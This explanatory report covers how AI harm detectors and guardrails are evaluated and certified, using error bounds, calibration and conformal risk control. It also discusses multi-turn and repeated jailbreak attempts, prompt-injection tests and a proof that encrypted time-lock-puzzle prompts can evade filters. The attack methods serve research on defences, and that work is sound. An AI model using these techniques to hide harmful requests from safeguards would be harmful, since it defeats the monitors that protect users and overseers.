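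Fresh adversarial testing can find some weaknesses before they cause an incident, but testers work within limits. Anthropic's paid attackers, for example, were looking for answers to ten specific questions about weapons. One of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, who had organized attack competitions, called full coverage "kind of a moving target" because new attacks and risks keep appearing. When a new harm is added to the list, a detector has no examples to learn from until someone collects them in each language and setting where the harm occurs.

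## What error rates and statistical guarantees establish

A test score measures how well a detector did on the test items. To predict how it will do on new messages, operators need statistics and an assumption about how those messages relate to the test items. Gaps in a dataset's coverage can make that assumption false. In the best case, the test items are a fair sample of the harmful messages the detector will receive.

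### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a detector catches all n harmful items in such a sample. If its true missed-harm rate is p, the probability of this perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability shrinks as p grows, and it reaches 5% when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

If a detector catches all n harmful items in a test, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its true missed-harm rate is below 3/n, because a detector with a higher rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A perfect score on 300 items puts the rate below 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 items.

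Every miss raises this upper limit. The exact limit, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is 0.47% for one miss in 1,000 items and 1.69% for ten misses.

The formula assumes independent items. For a perfect score on AdvBench's 520 prompts, it gives a bound of 0.6%. If near-duplicates reduced the effective number of prompts to 21, the lower of Kaur's illustrative figures, the bound would be about 13%.

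Choosing the detector with the best test score weakens the evidence that score provides, because a poor detector can score well by chance. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance that the bound is wrong among the candidates. With 20 candidates, the upper bound on the error rate of a detector that makes no mistakes on n test examples rises from about 3/n to about 6/n.

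### When harm is rare

A low missed-harm rate doesn't mean that most flags are right. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. The false-alarm rate is about as low as the one Anthropic measured for its 2026 detectors. A million requests would give these results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
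| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 500 | 999,400 | 999,900 |
| Total | 595 | 999,405 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 595 flags, or 16%, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99.95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. Showing that the rate is that low would take more than 31,000 harmless test items with no false alarms. Whether 16% of flags being right is enough depends on what happens after a flag. A human reviewer who finds one harmful request in every six flags is using time well, but an automatic system would close the accounts of about five innocent users for each guilty one.

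Developers can measure precision directly by having people review flags from live traffic. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing a model's training and performance, for a detector of child sexual abuse images, with a section on precision in live use. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the new detector would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive images. Its flags would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct. At one company that tried the detector early, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images.

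Reviewing only the requests a detector flags doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out the harmful requests the detector missed. In the example above, the five missed requests are among the 999,405 that the detector let through, so a reviewer would find about one for every 200,000 requests read. Developers therefore usually estimate recall by running the detector on a collection of items known to be harmful.

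Average recall can also hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that, on OpenAI's test images, the detector caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other makers of such detectors release no comparable figures.

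### Whether confidence scores are reliable

Reviewers can't check everything, so an operator might send them only the decisions about which a detector is least confident. This works if the detector's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested this with about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, roughly half of them harmful. Six general-purpose language models and four dedicated detectors judged the items. These are the results for the general-purpose models:

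| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 |

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers group the model's decisions by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its decisions that were right, and average the differences. All six models were overconfident. A model with a low calibration error can still be a poor detector. OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors but missed more than half the harmful items.

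A simple correction called temperature scaling reduces overconfidence. It divides the logarithm of the model's odds by a number T:

corrected log-odds = ln(P(flag) / P(don't flag)) / T

Hu chose T for each model using half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. With T = 2.7, a probability of 99% becomes 85%, and with T = 9.0 it becomes 62%. The correction cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But it never moves a probability across 50%, so it doesn't change which items the model flags.

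It also does not change the order of the items by confidence, which determines how useful human review is. When a reviewer took the least-confident half of Gemma's decisions, the error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, down from 17.3% on all items. For OLMo, the error rate on the remaining half was still 24.7%.

The corrected probabilities apply to a test in which half the items are harmful. On that test, a probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that an item is harmful. If only one item in 10,000 is harmful and the texts are otherwise similar, Bayes' rule gives odds of 19 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. An operator who used the test's probabilities on live traffic would greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged message is harmful.

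*Safety-Flag* also compares the models by the cost of their mistakes. If π is the share of harmful items and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the average cost per item is

cost = (1 − π) · false-alarm rate + π · λ · missed-harm rate

Hu finds that OLMo has the lowest expected loss of the six models when at most 5% of items are harmful, because it raises few false alarms. But if 1% of items are harmful and misses and false alarms are weighted equally, OLMo's expected loss is 0.10, while a detector that never flagged anything would have a loss of 0.01. Never flagging has a lower loss than all six models until a miss is weighted about 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. The choice of detector therefore depends heavily on this relative weight, λ, which can't be determined from a test set.

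The four dedicated detectors raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models, and their confidence was more accurate. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma, a Google detector whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed 50.2%.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a detector's threshold so that its missed-harm rate stays below a chosen limit, α. It doesn't require accurate probabilities, because it uses only the order of the scores. The developer collects n harmful items that the detector did not train on, known as the calibration set, and scores them. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the number k of these items that would get through. The right threshold is the highest one for which

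(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 is necessary because the guarantee concerns the next harmful item. If that item is drawn the same way as the n calibration items, its score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions when all the scores are ranked together. When the threshold lets k calibration items through, the new item can get through only if it lands in one of the lowest k + 1 positions, which has probability (k + 1)/(n + 1).

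With 199 calibration items and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most nine items, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 5%. With a limit of 0.1%, the developer needs at least 999 items, because even a threshold that lets none through must satisfy 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.001, where n is the number of calibration items. With fewer, only a threshold that flags everything meets the limit.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. With 199 items and nine misses, the true missed-harm rate averages 5% across those sets. The rate is between 2.4% and 8.4% for about 95% of the sets, and above 5% for about 46%. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that one particular threshold has a true rate of at most 5% can allow only four misses instead of nine, which lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms.

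The guarantee also requires the new item to be exchangeable with the calibration items, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 items is equally likely. If someone shuffled them, an observer could do no better than chance at picking out the new one. This condition holds for independent random draws from one unchanging source, but generally not for a mix of last year's jailbreaks and next year's.

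This requirement applies only to the harmful items. If users started asking more harmless questions about chemistry, the guarantee on missed harm would still hold, but the false-alarm rate could rise a lot.

### Three applications from 2026

#### Conversations

Some attackers spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies the conformal rule to whole conversations. Its system updates a score after each turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. The calibration set contains malicious conversations, each marked at the point where the chatbot first complies. A calibration conversation counts as a miss if the system would have stopped it too late.

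The score combines an existing detector's output with a measure of how unusual each turn is compared with a collection of harmless turns. Most of the test conversations came from one language model attacking another with 13 known strategies, and the rest used attacks written by people. Across 78 combinations of data, detector and setup, the researchers found no violation of the guarantee beyond what chance would explain.

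A guarantee on missed attacks sets no limit on false alarms, since a system that ended every conversation at once would also satisfy it. The team therefore also measured how many attacks succeeded when each system refused 5% of harmless conversations. In these tests, the chatbot had instructions to comply, so the detectors had to do most of the work:

| Source of attacks | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard | Conf-Guard |
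|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.2% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| People | 56.2% | 62.9% | 47.2% |

Conf-Guard did best in all three rows, but nearly half of the human attacks still succeeded against it. An operator could use the conformal rule to certify a 5% success rate for the human attacks, but the system would then have to refuse far more than 5% of harmless conversations.

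#### Prompts for a general-purpose judge

The conformal rule needs a score with an adjustable threshold. Many commercial language models return only an answer such as "block" or "allow", so the operator can adjust only the written instructions. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) presents two ways of choosing those instructions.

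The simpler method, CPS, has a language model write 20 candidate prompts. It tests them on a separate set of labelled examples and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound for each, corrected for the number of candidates. Of the prompts whose bound is below α, it picks the one that lets through the largest number of harmless items. If no prompt qualifies, it returns nothing, which happened in four of 12 tests on prompt injection.

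The second method, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites prompts based on their results. This could tailor a prompt to the examples used to test it, so CRISP reveals only limited information about those examples during the search. It found a qualifying prompt in all 12 tests. The table shows its results with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, on attacks hidden in outside content (BIPIA) and attacks in the user's message (Deepset).

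| Limit on missed attacks (α) | BIPIA: missed | BIPIA: harmless passed | Deepset: missed | Deepset: harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% | 4% | 94% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% | 5% | 99% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% | 9% | 100% |

The missed-attack rate stayed below the limit every time. The guarantee holds for the chosen prompt with 90% confidence, which makes it stronger than the conformal guarantee, which holds only on average. But at the strictest limit, the judge blocked 22% of BIPIA's harmless items. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about one in 2,200 blocked requests would be an attack. The prompt for that limit missed far fewer attacks than the limit allowed, so a less restrictive prompt might have qualified with a larger test set.

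Certification didn't make the judge much better at detecting attacks. PIGuard, an existing detector without a guarantee, missed 15% of BIPIA's attacks and let 86% of harmless items pass. CRISP's results at the 20% limit were almost the same.

#### Answers while the chatbot writes them

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) provides a statistical guarantee about the risk of a chatbot's answers. A detector checks the answer after each complete statement. If a statement looks too risky, the system deletes it and the chatbot tries again. The researchers generate answers to a calibration set of prompts and use the results to calculate an upper bound on the risk. They can also test many settings, such as how readily the system deletes a statement, and certify those that keep the risk below a chosen level.

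The definition of risk limits what this guarantee means. For a prompt x and an answer y, it is

risk(x, y) = 1 − G("safe" | x, y)

where G is the detector's own probability that the answer is safe. A low certified risk therefore means that the detector will seldom object to the answers, whether or not they are harmful. The method may even favor harm that the detector can't see, because the chatbot keeps trying until the detector accepts what it writes.

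The analysis also assumes that an answer with one unsafe statement is unsafe as a whole. This can be false when an answer quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The detector may reject the quotation before the chatbot has written the condemnation.

### When certificates fail

A certificate may be impossible to get at a reasonable cost. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the lowest possible cost for systems that may decline to answer. Suppose a system is wrong on a share μ of all items and wants an error rate of at most α on the items it answers. If it declines a share a, its total errors can't exceed α(1 − a) on the answered items plus a on the declined ones. It follows that

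μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a, so a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Kotte tested this on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions, but the arithmetic also applies to a harm detector that refers uncertain items to a person. Gemma was wrong on 17.3% of the items in *Safety-Flag*. If its confidence identified its mistakes perfectly, it could reduce its error rate on the remaining items to 8.4% by referring 9.7% of the items. In practice, it had to refer half. A detector with a more informative score could close this gap, but better statistics can't.

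Certificates can also fail when the data change. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 combinations where the system's ordinary error rate was above the target. The error rate exceeded the certified limit in 14 of them. A method that adjusts the threshold after each result failed in the same 14, although it worked well when the data changed gradually. A stricter monitor, which required evidence from the new data before certifying anything, certified none of the 16, which was the correct result.

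Both the adjusting method and the monitor need feedback on whether earlier decisions were right. This is a serious obstacle for harm detectors, because a harmful message they miss usually looks like any other message that got through, and the mistake goes unrecorded unless someone reports it.

Zhang and colleagues tried a milder change, calibrating on some attack strategies and testing on others. Their guarantee still held in most cases, but not all.

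#### Attackers who adapt

*Conf-Guard* allows for attackers who adapt to the detector within a conversation. If the developer picks attackers at random from a fixed pool, the conversations are still exchangeable even when each attacker adapts from message to message. But if attackers learn which conversations the finished system stops and share the methods that work, later conversations will differ from the calibration set.

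The guarantee also covers only a single attempt, and an attacker may try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts. In practice, attempts by the same attacker tend to succeed or fail together.

Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts on BIPIA with GPT-4o mini as the judge. With a CRISP prompt certified at 10%, at most 7% of attacks succeeded, even when the attacker could try each one 100 times. With a prompt from an ordinary optimizer, MIPROv2, 80% succeeded within 40 tries. The CRISP result is encouraging, but the researchers point out that their guarantee doesn't cover it, so a cleverer attacker might do better.

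#### Wrong labels

A certificate for missed harm applies to items like those labelled harmful in the calibration set. Suppose annotators wrongly label 10% of harmful requests as harmless, and a detector trained on similar labels lets all of those through. The calibration set doesn't contain them, so the developer can still certify a missed-harm rate of 5%. The true rate is

0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 100% = 14.5%

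The opposite mistake, labeling harmless text as harmful, makes a detector too strict. In the example with 199 calibration items, the detector can miss at most nine. If ten of the items are actually harmless and get low scores, the threshold must be low enough to flag at least one of them, and the detector will then flag many similar harmless messages in use.

Both kinds of error are likely in practice, since BeaverTails' annotators disagreed on whether a pair was safe about 18% of the time. A larger calibration set wouldn't help if its labels contained the same mistakes.

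### A theorem about filtering

Better data and labels can improve a detector, but for some language models no fast filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* for filters that run significantly faster than the model and can't see its internal workings, even if they can study its answers during training. The filter must also accept most innocent prompts, since otherwise it could block every harmful prompt by rejecting everything.

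The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the version that the researchers use, the solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod N

where N is the product of two large secret primes and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square it t times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut.

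In a toy version with r = 2, t = 10 and N = 77, the slow way takes ten squarings modulo 77, which give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. A person who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
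2. The attacker has a simple language model write an innocent-looking prompt. Such a model normally picks each word with the help of random numbers, and the attacker supplies the disguised digits instead.
3. The target model works backward from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the finished prompt from the simple model's other prompts, however good its training data are. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Quantum computers could break this version, though newer versions may withstand them.

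The paper also shows that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, no practical filter can detect the harmful prompts, even one with more computing time than the model. This result needs only the weaker assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A similar result covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. If a hidden watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a filter limited to those edits won't remove a hidden request.

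Filters on a model's answers also have a proven limit, but only where harm is hard to recognize. In the proof, whether an answer is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden in it. The researchers compare such an answer to a complex business plan whose discriminatory effects appear only when a company carries it out.

#### What the theorem leaves possible

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Their theorem supports this as a statement about all possible models, but it can't be used to estimate how often a filter will fail on any existing one. They acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

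The attack is contrived because the target model must already be able to extract and decrypt the hidden request. An ordinary chatbot would need instructions, which a filter could look for, much as Anthropic's 2025 detectors flagged any conversation in which someone taught the chatbot a cipher. A developer who doesn't trust a model's maker has more reason to worry, because the maker could have built in the ability.

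The theorem doesn't cover several defenses. A filter with as much computing time as the model could solve the puzzle itself, though this would require a lot of extra computation. A detector such as Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's internal calculations, might recognize the request after the model has decrypted it. A filter on answers can also block a reply that is visibly harmful, because hiding a request for bomb-making instructions doesn't hide the instructions in the reply.

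The theorem is also compatible with conformal risk control, which would still give a valid guarantee if the calibration set contained these disguised prompts. But a filter that can't tell disguised prompts from innocent ones flags both at nearly the same rate, so a threshold certified to catch 95% of the disguised prompts would also block about 95% of the innocent ones.
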